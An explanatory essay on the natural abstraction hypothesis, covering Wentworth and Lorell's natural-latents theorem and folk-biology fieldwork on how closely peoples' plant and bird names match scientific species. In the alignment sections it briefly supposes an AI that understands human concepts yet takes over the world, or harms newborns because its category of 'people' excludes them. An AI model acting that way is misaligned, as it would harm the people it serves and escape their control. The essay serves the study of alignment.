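# Folk biology and cross-cultural category convergence as evidence about natural abstractions

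## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the argument from cultures

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds, human or not, will arrive at roughly the same abstractions because of how the world is structured. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), developed it in a series of online essays from 2020 onwards, and stated it most directly in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is about minds in general, but we can examine only a few kinds of mind.

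In anthropology, folk biology is the study of how people classify and reason about plants and animals in everyday life. Researchers have spent decades comparing communities that had little or no contact with one another. These communities often seem to divide the living world in much the same way, while their categories for relatives, social groups and roles appear to differ more. If this contrast is real, it may be evidence about which human categories an artificial mind would share.

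### What an abstraction is

Here, an abstraction is a summary that drops most detail about a thing and keeps what is useful for prediction. Wentworth's stock example is a gear. It contains a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting what the gearbox will do requires only the angle to which the gear has turned. *Public Static* (2020), his general account of the idea, gives more examples. An astronomer calculating the sun's path treats other stars as point masses, because at such distances only each star's total mass, momentum and centre-of-mass position matter. A street map of New York leaves out potholes, power lines and building facades, but a walker can still use it to find the shortest way to Central Park.

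Usefulness for prediction cannot by itself separate a good summary from an arbitrary one, because any summary helps predict the things it carries information about. Wentworth therefore asks what is useful for predicting things far away. The moving air between a tree and a person on the next hill adds noise that wipes out information about the position of each molecule in the tree. The abstraction keeps the small amount of information that gets through, and a person who already has it would learn nothing more about distant things by studying the lost detail. Two parts of a computer chip a few microns apart can also be far apart in this sense, if enough noisy components lie between them.

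### What the hypothesis claims

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most systems in our physical world, the information about a system that matters far away from it can be summarized in far fewer numbers than it takes to describe the whole system. The second is that these summaries are the objects and concepts of ordinary human thought. The third is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries.

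The last part rests mostly on limited capacity. A mind that could track every molecule wouldn't need abstractions, but real minds must leave information out, and the obvious information to keep is whatever remains relevant far away. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth supports this with findings that neural networks of various designs, trained on various data, represent the concept "tree" with something as simple as the activity of a single neuron. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he adds that a baby learns what "apple" means from one or two examples. By his rough count, a learner with no prior idea of which groupings are worth a word would need about two to the power of a million examples. Something must therefore limit the possible groupings in advance. Natural abstractions would do this, but so might a peculiarity of human brains.

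The hypothesis allows minds to lack some abstractions. People on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, and an alien with no interest in the earth's surface would have no concept of trees. But Wentworth claims, in his replies to comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, that the available concepts are roughly discrete. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but there is no continuous range of slightly different tree-like concepts it could have instead.

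A people's lack of a word for snow is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis. It would count more against the hypothesis if a people lived among the same trees as their neighbours but grouped them in a way that cut across their neighbours' groupings. Even then, the hypothesis might be defensible. Asked in the interview about writers who counted whales as fish, Wentworth said that whales lie at the edge of two real clusters, fish and mammals, and that the better grouping depends on whether one is studying body shape or genes. That is reasonable for whales, but the same reply, applied freely, could excuse almost any disagreement about categories.

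In a comment on the 2021 essay, John Maxwell distinguished the "useful abstraction hypothesis", that there is a manageable stock of good abstractions which includes the human ones, from the "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is one natural set and everybody converges on it. Variation between cultures is strong evidence against the unique abstraction hypothesis, but much weaker evidence against the useful one, since different peoples may have drawn different abstractions from the same stock.

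Some researchers doubt more than uniqueness. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in concepts alien to ours wherever it matters. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position, that minds share concepts when they face similar data and pressures but may stop sharing them when those change.

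### Three terms for comparing categories

A folk taxonomy is a community's everyday classification of plants and animals. It usually has levels. In everyday English, for example, an oak is a kind of tree, and a tree is a kind of plant.

The extension of a category is the set of things it applies to. "Fish" had a wider extension for a writer who counted whales as fish than it has for a modern zoologist. Fieldworkers can record extensions, which makes them convenient to compare. *Birds and Words* matched an existing taxonomy of bird names in Zapotec, a group of languages of southern Mexico, with records of how often people observe each species. It examined whether common birds and large birds are more likely to have a name, and how many other species share that name. How often people see a bird seemed to affect the extension of its name, but the researchers suspected that resemblance between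 birds matters more.

A partition is a way of dividing a whole domain into categories. English calls both a father's brother and a mother's brother "uncle", while Latin called the first *patruus* and the second *avunculus*. Speakers of the two languages had the same kinds of relatives but partitioned them differently.

None of this settles what people think about the things they group. Stringer (2024) argues that the long-running debate between universalists and relativists over folk biology rests on a false choice, because people share ways of perceiving living kinds while the meanings of their words for those kinds vary between languages. Two communities could classify exactly the same animals as owls but have different ideas of what an owl is.

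### Why an AI's categories matter

What people and machines value is defined in terms of the categories they think in. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says he cares about his trousers, windows and trees, but hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields, even though his trousers consist entirely of them. Likewise, if a powerful AI system came to care somewhat about people, whether by design or by luck, that care would have to attach to something in the system's own picture of the world.

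So who benefits depends on what those categories include. An AI might sincerely care about "people" but have a category of people that excludes newborn babies or includes lifelike recordings. It could then do a great deal of harm without malice and without ever being wrong by its own standards.

If the hypothesis holds for the categories in question, the problem becomes much easier. AISafety.info (2024), an introductory site on the subject, describes a hopeful case in which engineers find the right concept inside the system and build a goal from it, or teach the concept with little data if the system lacks it. According to the site, any specific human conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but some parts of human values, and some of the things that feed into them, are more likely to be.

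Sharing our categories would still not make an AI care about anyone. Wentworth remarks in the comments on the 2021 essay that an AI with a perfect grasp of what people mean by "a strawberry on a plate" would produce the strawberry, but might be willing to take over the world while doing so. An AI would need categories that match ours to care about the right beings, but the match would not motivate it to care.

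### The argument from cultures

Put together, the anthropology and the hypothesis suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Categories of living things converge across cultures.
2. Categories of relatives, social groups and roles converge less.
3. Agreement across cultures is evidence of agreement across minds in general.
4. Care for people depends on categories of relatives, groups and roles, or on others like them.

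The conclusion is that an artificial mind would probably share our categories for things like trees and birds, but would be less likely to share the ones it would need to care about us. This argument is a reconstruction; parts of it are in print, but nobody appears to have published the whole.

The first two premises together describe a proposed convergence gradient, in which agreement is lower for social categories than for living kinds. Both are claims about human beings, and fieldwork can test them if researchers measure the two domains in the same way.

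The argument needs more from the third premise than its wording suggests: agreement between cultures must count as evidence that an artificial mind would share human categories, and disagreement as evidence that it would not. The second inference seems better supported. All humans have much the same brain, senses and body size. When they agree about birds, those similarities might be the whole explanation, and an artificial mind without them might not agree at all. When people disagree despite those similarities, it is hard to see why a mind less like theirs would be more likely to agree.

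As the snow example suggests, categories may differ between cultures because the things being categorized differ. Two villages on the same hillside see much the same birds, but they may have quite different rules about marriage and inheritance. If so, their words for relatives describe different social worlds, and the differences between those words don't necessarily show that the villagers would divide the same world differently. A newcomer who learned either village's rules might recover its categories without much trouble. The argument therefore requires that some variation in social categories remain after accounting for differences between the societies themselves.

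An artificial mind might also learn social categories only because people use them. One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* observed that when enough influential agents use an otherwise unnatural abstraction, it becomes useful for predicting what happens elsewhere, and so becomes natural. Wentworth agreed. A system that has to predict a family's behaviour would benefit from learning whom the family calls "uncle", but it might not use that category for any purpose of its own.

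### Where the parts appear in print

Maxwell's comment comes closest to making the whole argument. He thought the strong form of the hypothesis was "pretty much false" because languages, cultures and even academic fields arrive at different abstractions, although humans have nearly identical cognitive architectures. In response to Wentworth's remark that a handful of variables is enough for prediction across the sciences, Maxwell said that the social sciences are a notable exception and that human values seem to belong with the subject matter of the social sciences. These points cover most of premises 2 and 4, and the pessimistic direction of premise 3. But he did not claim that cultures agree on living kinds, and his examples of disagreement include the colour blue and the number zero, which are not social categories.

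Another commenter argued that outsiders can recover a human concept only if it depends mainly on the thing it refers to and not on human history or biology, so some concepts should be easier to recover than others. "Tree" is more likely to meet this condition than "justice", because ideas of justice probably depend heavily on innate social instincts, which are complicated and might have evolved differently.

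A third comment describes a case that fits the gradient badly. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, though it is sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators had extreme difficulty with Western charts. Islands and stars are physical, so the line between convergent and divergent categories cannot simply be the line between the physical and the social. One can reply that the sea and sky fixed a set of workable abstractions and both groups chose from it. This reply is compatible with Maxwell's useful version of the hypothesis but not with the unique one.

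The objection from culture can also be applied to AI. If one system trained on English text and another trained on Chinese text formed different abstractions, it would be unclear which set was the natural one. Wentworth discussed the cultural objection on the forum LessWrong in December 2021 and conceded a good part of it. He wrote that arguments from the wide differences in values between distant cultures were the main kind that made him doubt whether human values are a natural abstraction.

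### Values and the things people value

His concession covered only values, not the things people value. He had not separated the two in *Alignment By Default*, which compared human values to the branching pattern of a tree, a property of a natural abstraction and not quite an abstraction itself. He gave "maybe a 70% chance" that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If they did, he saw only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that further training would aim a system at that representation without special effort by the developers.

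In the 2021 exchange he said that his earlier 70 per cent had been for the hypothesis together with the claim that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. By then he put that at 85 per cent or more. He was less sure whether human values themselves are natural, and gave no figure. This restatement narrows his original claim, because the 2020 essay refers to "human values" throughout. These numbers are all one researcher's judgement, not measurements.

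People in different societies disagree about why liberty matters and how much of it to give up for order or equality. To disagree about this, they must have roughly the same thing in mind, which is some evidence that they share a concept of liberty even where they value it differently. It is weak evidence that the concept is a natural abstraction, because empire and trade have long spread political ideas around the world.

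The distinction challenges the fourth premise most. If caring about people means weighing liberty against order as some particular society does, then an AI needs human values themselves, and the cultural record is discouraging. But it may need only the inputs to those values, the most obvious of which is the category "human being". Wentworth thinks it "pretty obvious" that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree". Human beings are a species of animal, so the most important category would be among the living kinds, where the first premise predicts agreement.

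## What would make a category common to different minds

An intuition that humans share is poor evidence about minds that aren't human. Many people share Wentworth's sense that some categories are obviously natural. *A visual guide to natural latents* starts from the intuition that almost anyone shown a mixed bunch of tulips and sunflowers will see two kinds of thing, even if they know little botany. A better test of whether other minds would make the same distinction would not depend on how the flowers look to us.

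Two minds that predict the world equally well don't necessarily share categories. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the point that two models of the world can make exactly the same testable predictions while working quite differently inside. One mind might predict what birds do by using a concept of species, and another might do equally well without any such concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which someone could always work out one mind's concept from the other's.

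### Mediation and redundancy

Two imagined ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with latents, which are variables in a model that are not directly observed. A bird's species is a latent for someone who sees only its feathers.

A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value. Suppose a die is loaded, but nobody knows how. A run of sixes then makes another six more likely. But someone who knew the loading would learn nothing about the next roll from earlier ones, so the loading mediates between the rolls.

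A latent is redundant if an observer could recover it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bicycle, in which any small patch of the frame shows the bicycle's colour. In symbols, H(latent | X₁) and H(latent | X₂) must both be close to zero, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

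A natural latent is a latent variable that both mediates and is redundant. One example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container. It is redundant because measuring any one region gives the temperature, and it mediates because, given the temperature, the motions of molecules in that region carry no information about the motions in another region some distance away.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

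The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent over the same observations. Suppose Alice's latent is redundant, so she can compute it from either X₁ or X₂ alone and always get the same answer. Suppose Bob's latent is a mediator, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Alice's two answers must then also be independent given Bob's latent. Since the answers are always equal, they can be independent only if Bob's latent leaves no uncertainty about them, which means it determines Alice's latent.

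Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so it matters that the theorem tolerates error:

H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ mediation error + redundancy error for X₁ + redundancy error for X₂

The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other once we know Bob's latent. Each redundancy error is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one part. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and seeing either batch leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias can have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about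 the first batch's majority.

If Alice's latent is natural, it can always be computed from Bob's, provided that Bob's satisfies the mediation condition. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob can translate between them and are using the same concept in different notation.

Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob may use any mediator, including X₁ itself, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Suppose X₁ is a bird's wing and X₂ is its bill. Bob might have no concept of species and simply remember every wing he sees. If Alice's concept is to follow from any mediator Bob might use, it must follow from the wing alone. By the same reasoning, it must also follow from the bill alone.

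The guarantee covers only the information Bob has, and he might never use it as a category. Alice could extract the species from his memory of the wing, but he may have no word for the species and no interest in it. Wentworth and Lorell give only an informal argument that minds will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so it suits a system that has to compress its observations before predicting anything. It is also the largest possible redundant latent, so it suits a system that must keep working when one of its inputs fails.

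### Two species of bird

Imagine a lake with two equally common species of bird. An observer in the reeds sees a wing at one moment and a bill at another. Before either sighting, there is one bit of uncertainty about the species. Suppose each part indicates the right species 99 per cent of the time, and that errors about the wing are unrelated to errors about the bill. Species then mediates exactly, and the uncertainty after seeing the wing is

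H(species | wing) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

The bill leaves the same amount of uncertainty about the species. By the theorem, anyone else whose latent mediates between wing and bill has at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the species, however differently they think. That is about as much as remains after a sighting that is wrong one time in forty.

If each part misleads 30 per cent of the time, one part leaves about 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The bound rises to 1.76 bits, which is more than the single bit of uncertainty at the start. The bound guarantees nothing once the error rate passes about 11 per cent. A mind without the concept of species would also lose little at a 30 per cent error rate. The concept explains all the information that the wing carries about the bill, but that is only about 0.02 bits, compared with 0.86 bits at a 1 per cent error rate.

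Even at 1 per cent the species is not an exact natural latent, and hardly any real category could be. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which two observers see the same coin toss, so each can report it and be certain that the other will agree. Suppose that, 1 per cent of the time, an unrelated toss replaces what one of them sees. The mutual information between their views falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but neither observer can now compute anything informative from their own view and be certain that the other's result will match.

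How closely a concept can approach the ideal depends on what it describes. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates this for two measurements that vary together in a bell-curve pattern, as the wing and bill lengths of birds of various sizes might. It defines the redundancy error as the information about the latent that the second measurement would add for an observer who already has the first. If the latent has to explain the entire link between two very similar measurements, this error is about half a bit. If the latent may leave some of the link unexplained, the best compromise is a redundancy error of about a fifth of a bit, with about the same amount of the link left unexplained.

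By the same measure, species in the 1 per cent example has a redundancy error of only 0.06 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. In this comparison, two minds could agree more precisely on a category with a clear gap around it than on a position on a continuous scale. The essay's author suspects that this is part of why minds and other systems store information in discrete forms such as words and genes.

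Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a latent meets the looser standard of redundancy, another latent meets the strict one. Their theorem could then use the strict standard without losing generality. They later withdrew the proof in an update to their online post about *Natural Latents* because it had a fatal flaw. By July 2026 the question had been answered for bell-curve distributions, but the general question was still open, with a $500 bounty on it.

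### Sex, age and the choice of parts

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an introductory essay, includes an exercise in which the reader takes any proposed natural latent, finds a complication that would spoil it, and then finds a latent that allows for the complication. Birds provide an example of such a complication, since in many species males, females and young look different.

Suppose the males of both species at the lake have darker wings and brighter bills, and either part reveals the sex with 1 per cent error. An observer who already knows the species can still use a dark wing to predict a bright bill. The wing provides 0.86 bits of information about the bill beyond what species provides, so species no longer mediates between them. If young birds have speckled wings and pale bills, age also links the two parts.

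Species is still redundant, since each part still reveals it, so anyone with a full explanation of the birds' appearance can work out the species. But the species alone no longer gives the full explanation. If one person sorts the birds only by species and another only by sex, both have found something real, but neither can recover the other's grouping from their own. The natural latent is the combination of species and sex, which gives four kinds of bird instead of two, or more if we count ages.

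Whether species is a natural category depends on how we divide up the observations. Suppose we split a large flock of a single species into two halves, instead of comparing one bird's wing and bill. Both halves contain dark males and pale females in similar proportions, so we can identify the species from either half. Once we know the species, the first half gives us almost no further information about the second. A reply in the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Math* makes the same point about samples of men and women: the statistical average has to stay the same when one person drops out, but the individuals may vary a great deal.

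English has words for both sets of categories. "Chicken" corresponds to the flock, and "hen" and "cock" correspond to the individual bird. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to split the world into X₁ and X₂. If they split it differently, they may get different categories that are equally natural.

### How much Alice and Bob must already share

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else, so they needn't have identical senses or equal knowledge. But almost agreeing about X₁ and X₂ is not enough, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows with a channel that carries a million-bit message.

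Alice is almost certain that the channel works and that the output will match the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and that the output will be unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure of the distance between sets of predictions, they are only about 50 bits apart, which is tiny compared with the length of the message. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because he expects no connection between input and output.

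One commenter replied that Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the world, and that people and AI systems probably don't differ in this way. That seems right for most everyday objects. A later addition to the essay also proves that one way of constructing latents does carry over between similar sets of predictions, though the bound weakens as the number of parts grows. Still, similar problems arise in ordinary life. People who have never seen a caterpillar turn into a butterfly have little reason to put the two in one category, and seeing it once could change that.

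*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) starts from a single mind's whole record of experience, so it doesn't have to assume that minds make matching predictions. It divides the record into parts, or concepts, such that anyone who lost one part could rebuild it from the others. The best division is the one that adds the fewest bits when the parts are described separately instead of together. New experience goes to whichever concept can describe it most briefly, so the boundaries between concepts move, as they did when astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet.

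On this account, a concept takes little explanation when both people have experience of the thing it describes. A one-line dictionary entry is enough to connect the English and Chinese words for a horse, but people who have never seen a horse would need a description of its anatomy, its behaviour and how it differs from other animals. Sharing a concept is therefore a matter of degree, measured by how much explanation is needed.

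### A mother's brother

The choice of observations matters even more for kinship categories. If the observations are the bodies of a girl and her mother's brother, "mother's brother" is not a natural latent, because redundancy requires each body to be enough by itself to reveal the relationship. Nothing about his body alone shows that he is her mother's brother, and nothing about hers shows that she has one. A genetic test might detect the relationship, but it would do so by comparing the two bodies.

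The observations can be how each villager speaks to the man and the girl and behaves towards them. If a girl's mother's brother helps to arrange her marriage in this village, and people address him accordingly, each villager's conduct is a clue to whether the man is the girl's mother's brother. One villager's conduct might mislead an observer 30 per cent of the time, leaving 0.88 bits of uncertainty. But the majority among 25 such villagers would mislead less than 2 per cent of the time, leaving at most 0.13 bits. Two groups of 25 villagers can then serve as X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell group the rolls of their loaded die in the same way, and get a much tighter bound by comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500 than by treating 1,000 rolls as 1,000 separate parts.

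These figures assume that each villager's behaviour misleads independently of the others'. If the villagers gossip, or if half of them dislike the man, their behaviour will be correlated in ways the kinship category does not explain, just as sex connected the wing and the bill. An observer would then need a finer category, such as "mother's brother who is out of favour".

So a category can be natural relative to one community's behaviour but not relative to human bodies or to another community's behaviour. Suppose Latin speakers treated a father's brother and a mother's brother differently. The English category "uncle" would not mediate in their community, because someone who knew only that a man was an uncle could still learn from one relative's conduct towards him what to expect from another's. The theorem does not predict that Latin and English will agree, because their speakers observe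 different behaviour.

The choice of observations also matters for AI. A commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining. A system that saw only recordings of the villagers' bodies could not tell who was a mother's brother, but their conversations would give it the observations it needed.

### One best abstraction or several good ones

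The theorem gives some support to Maxwell's "unique abstraction hypothesis", since two natural latents over the same observations carry the same information. But this uniqueness holds only if the two minds already agree on the predictions and the parts. Otherwise, there are at least two good ways to sort the lake's birds, which seems closer to Maxwell's "useful abstraction hypothesis", that there is a manageable number of good abstractions.

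In his comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Maxwell cites competing schools of scientists, who describe the same phenomenon in different terms. He also argues that independence is only one standard for choosing a summary. We might prefer the summary that is simplest, compresses the data most, or best removes noise, and these may differ. It is also unclear how much a summary should include. Even if we know the few numbers in the ideal gas law, checking a box of gas for wind currents would improve predictions a little. In another commenter's example from botany, about eight traits of plant species, such as height, seed size and leaf thickness, reduce to two dimensions that account for about 80 per cent of the variation. That figure gives no reason to keep two dimensions instead of one or three.

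Limited memory makes the problem worse. If even the best summary is too large for a mind to hold, the mind must discard something useful, and what it can discard depends on its goals. One commenter suspected that concepts formed this way would be less unique. Hunters and herbalists, for example, might have good reason to simplify the same forest differently.

Wentworth argues that the options remain few and distinct. Another commenter objected that concepts should shift gradually with a mind's values and training, as the best way to compress a picture of a dog presumably would. Wentworth answered with the example of points scattered in six clumps. One method of grouping might find all six, another a top and a bottom group, and a third left, middle and right groups. Methods might differ slightly about where a clump ends, but they would not produce a continuous range of groupings between six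 and two.

This is a good reply to the charge that categories can vary without limit, but it weakens the hypothesis that there is only one set of categories to find. The data contain both a division into top and bottom and a division into left, middle and right, and the two cut across each other.

Maxwell remains optimistic about AI. He expects that a system could learn enough useful abstractions to include the human ones. Someone would then have to find those, so he puts more weight than Wentworth's hypothesis would require on checking whether a particular abstraction in the machine matches one of ours.

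### Abstractions that similar learners share

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* keeps the claim that minds often agree but is more cautious about why, using convergent evolution as its model. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and evolved a very different body. By analogy, minds should reach the same abstraction when they have similar data, pressures and aims, and only a few solutions work well.

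Some of the conditions apply to almost every mind. Computation uses energy, so any physical mind has reason to compress what it knows. Describing an apple's atoms exactly would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as those for its position and momentum, are often enough. Other conditions vary between minds. Human concepts suit things that are roughly a metre long, weigh about a kilogram and change over about a second, and an animal that relied on smell or sonar would form different abstractions from one that relied on sight.

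According to the essay, visiting aliens would probably share our arithmetic and our concept of an object, but they would share our concepts of money and promises only if they had studied the earth or learned from human data. This ordering resembles the convergence gradient, although here the social categories come last because fewer minds have the relevant data.

Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, mostly give ordinary photographs the same labels people would, but this agreement can fail when someone optimizes the input. For example, a search can find small changes to a photograph of an apple that make the program label it a toaster with high confidence, though to us it may look like the same apple with faint noise over it. Searching for the picture that the program rates as most apple-like also leads to images that a person wouldn't choose.

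According to the essay, Fort and colleagues reduced the gap by giving classifiers each image at several resolutions and requiring consistent answers across them. The changes that fooled the classifiers then made sense to people. One change turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. The essay concludes that systems that learn from internet images converge on a human-like category of elephant, but that this depends on a design that treats the same object consistently at different scales.

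Several commenters doubted that this was a different hypothesis. One said the essay had not clearly explained how features of the world differ from abstractions that similar learners share. This commenter thought the original hypothesis relies only on pressures that nearly every mind faces, to predict well and to use little time and memory, and that it would lose the strength that makes it interesting if minds needed more than that in common. Another commenter, replying to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, compared the two ideas to the repeated evolution of wings and the physics of flight, since wings would not have evolved repeatedly without the physics.

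The comparison with wings is fair, but it doesn't remove the difference. Physics allows flight but doesn't determine which animals will fly. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research, likewise separates the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the mathematical claim about what those abstractions are. Either could be true without the other. The classifiers, however, are a less decisive example than they seem. They classify the altered pictures differently than we do, so their predictions never matched ours on all images, and the theorem did not require our categories to match.

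In another dispute, one commenter argued that natural abstractions require a single correct way of measuring similarity. Two colours may be close together when measured by their red, green and blue content but far apart when measured by hue, saturation and lightness. Another person replied that information theory does not depend on such choices, and gave an example. They drew points from two overlapping sources and warped the picture until no clusters were visible, but could still infer fairly reliably which source each point came from. This fits the theorem, because relabelling the values of an observation leaves its entropy unchanged. We must still choose which observations to compare, as the birds and the villagers show.

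The two hypotheses differ most in their predictions about minds unlike ours. One commenter suggested that ideas of "good" might converge across human cultures because we all descend from social primates that cooperated in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and that intelligent social insects might not share those ideas. Human categories for birds could likewise depend on our shared ancestry, and other minds might not have them. Both hypotheses predict that separate peoples will often agree about birds, so researchers would have to change the learner to tell them apart, as Fort and colleagues did when they altered how a classifier processes images.

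## How closely folk names for plants and animals match scientific species

Peoples on opposite sides of the Pacific have few wild species in common, so researchers compare each people's categories with scientific classification instead of comparing them directly. If a hunter in New Guinea and a farmer in Mexico both divide their local birds much as an ornithologist would, they presumably divide birds in similar ways.

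This evidence is indirect and can miss real agreement, since two peoples might share a category that scientists don't use. The results also depend heavily on which folk categories a researcher counts. One team analysed the same people's plant names twice and reached opposite conclusions.

### Five ranks and three kinds of match

In 1973 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven proposed that folk taxonomies all over the world have up to five ranks. These English examples come from Stringer's *Folkbiology in endangered languages*:

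| Rank | Plants | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Unique beginner | plant | animal |
| Life form | tree | fish |
| Generic | willow | trout |
| Specific | pussy willow | rainbow trout |
| Varietal | rosegold pussy willow | coastal rainbow trout |

The generic is the rank of everyday names such as willow, oak and robin. Boster explains in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology* that generics are the most numerous categories and the ones children learn first. A language usually has only five to ten life forms, which together include most of the generics. The unique beginner often has no name. Specifics and varietals come in small sets, often for plants and animals that matter to people, and their names usually add a modifier to the name of the category above. Groups between the generic and the life form, such as evergreens or songbirds, are rare.

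A folk category may match one scientific species exactly, cover several species, or cover only part of one. In *Wild plant folk nomenclature of the Mongol herdsmen*, Liu (2013) reports that herders in Inner Mongolia use the name *zhergen* only for the shrub *Ephedra sinica*, while their name *husu* covers two species of birch. Sweet corn, popcorn and dent corn are separate folk categories within a single species, *Zea mays*.

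Splitting one species into several folk categories is a milder disagreement with science than lumping several species into one. Anyone who knows that a plant is popcorn can work out that it is *Zea mays*, but someone who knows only that a tree is *husu* cannot tell which species of birch it is. A people who split species would therefore pass Wentworth and Lorell's test of working out one concept from another, even if their list of names looked quite unlike a botanist's.

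### The early counts

Ernst Mayr, an ornithologist and evolutionary biologist, spent several months with hunters in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea. He reported in 1963 that they had 136 names for the area's 137 bird species, with one name covering two species and each of the others matching exactly one. Ludwig, in *Revamping the Metaphysics of Ethnobiological Classification*, notes that Mayr often made such remarks in passing while arguing that species are real and not invented by biologists. The figure is better read as an expert's recollection, offered in support of that argument, than as the result of a survey.

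Jared Diamond's study of the Fore, another New Guinea people, was more systematic. In 1966 he reported that 85 per cent of their 110 bird categories matched scientific ones exactly. Like Mayr, he took this as evidence that species are objectively real.

The pioneering work on plants was Harold Conklin's 1954 dissertation on the Hanunóo of the Philippines. He recorded more than 1,800 mutually exclusive plant categories in a flora that botanists divided into fewer than 1,300 species. The Hanunóo must have split many species. But we can't tell from these totals how many categories matched a species. A thousand species might have had exactly one name each, with the other 300 split into 800 categories, or there might have been hardly any exact matches.

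Berlin read this dissertation during his own fieldwork in southern Mexico. In 1992, he recalled that the Hanunóo plant categories closely resembled those he had been recording. But in his first published results he had stressed differences, as did many other anthropologists of the time. According to Ludwig, a 1964 review of the field concluded that other cultures' species and genus categories normally do not coincide with those of Western science.

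### One team, two conclusions

Berlin was studying the Tzeltal, a Maya people of Chiapas. In 1966 he, Breedlove and Raven published an analysis that counted only terminal categories, defined as "any taxon which includes no other taxa". Boster reports that of the 200 categories in their sample, 82 (41 per cent) covered more than one botanical species, 68 (34 per cent) matched exactly one, and 50 (25 per cent) split a species. The team concluded that Tzeltal categories did not correspond to botanical species in any predictable way.

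Usefulness seemed to explain the pattern better. The Tzeltal tended to divide crops and other useful species into several named kinds, and to group species of no economic importance under a single name. Even the 68 matches were doubtful evidence that Tzeltal and scientific categories had arisen independently. Introduced species were especially likely to match, and according to Ludwig, the team attributed most of the matches to contact with Hispanic culture.

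In 1973 the same team compared generics with scientific categories instead. If farmers distinguish sweet corn, popcorn and dent corn, for example, the 1966 method counts three categories, none of which matches a species, while the 1973 method counts one, corn, which matches exactly. Using essentially the same data, the team found that folk classification corresponded much more closely to scientific classification, and Berlin denounced the "relativistic position I once espoused myself".

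There are good reasons to prefer the second unit, the generic. People treat generics as special in ways unrelated to botany. *The Evolution of Inclusive Folk-Biological Labels and the Cultural Maintenance of Meaning* (Hong 2023) reports from fieldwork in southwest China that villagers shown a picture of a plant or animal and asked "What is this?" almost always answered with a generic. The 1966 unit also penalizes detailed knowledge, because the Tzeltal's measured agreement with botanists would rise if they forgot the differences between their varieties of corn.

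Still, the team chose its new unit after seeing the results with the old one. It also needed complicated rules to decide which categories were generics, based partly on the form of their names. A category with a simple name was a generic if it had no subdivisions, or if its subdivisions had compound names, such as white pine within pine. If the subdivisions had simple names, the category was a life form.

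Boster lists some awkward results of the rules for ranking folk names. "Dog" includes hound, setter and terrier, so the rules make it a life form, like "bird" or "tree", and they do the same with "cat", "horse" and "cattle". The Awajún of Peru have a word, *kuish*, for plants that grow on other plants. It covers a wider range of species than their word for palms, which is a life form, but the rules make it a generic because the Awajún don't subdivide it. These exceptions show that the generic rank is less clear-cut than the five-part scheme suggests, though they don't obviously favour agreement with science.

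The choice of rank can account for only part of the improvement. If all 50 categories that split a species in 1966 became exact matches, the share of matches would rise from 34 to 59 per cent, because 82 categories would still cover several species. To get much closer agreement, a researcher would also have to count a name as a match when it covers a whole genus or family. That may be reasonable, but it is a second decision that also increases the measured agreement.

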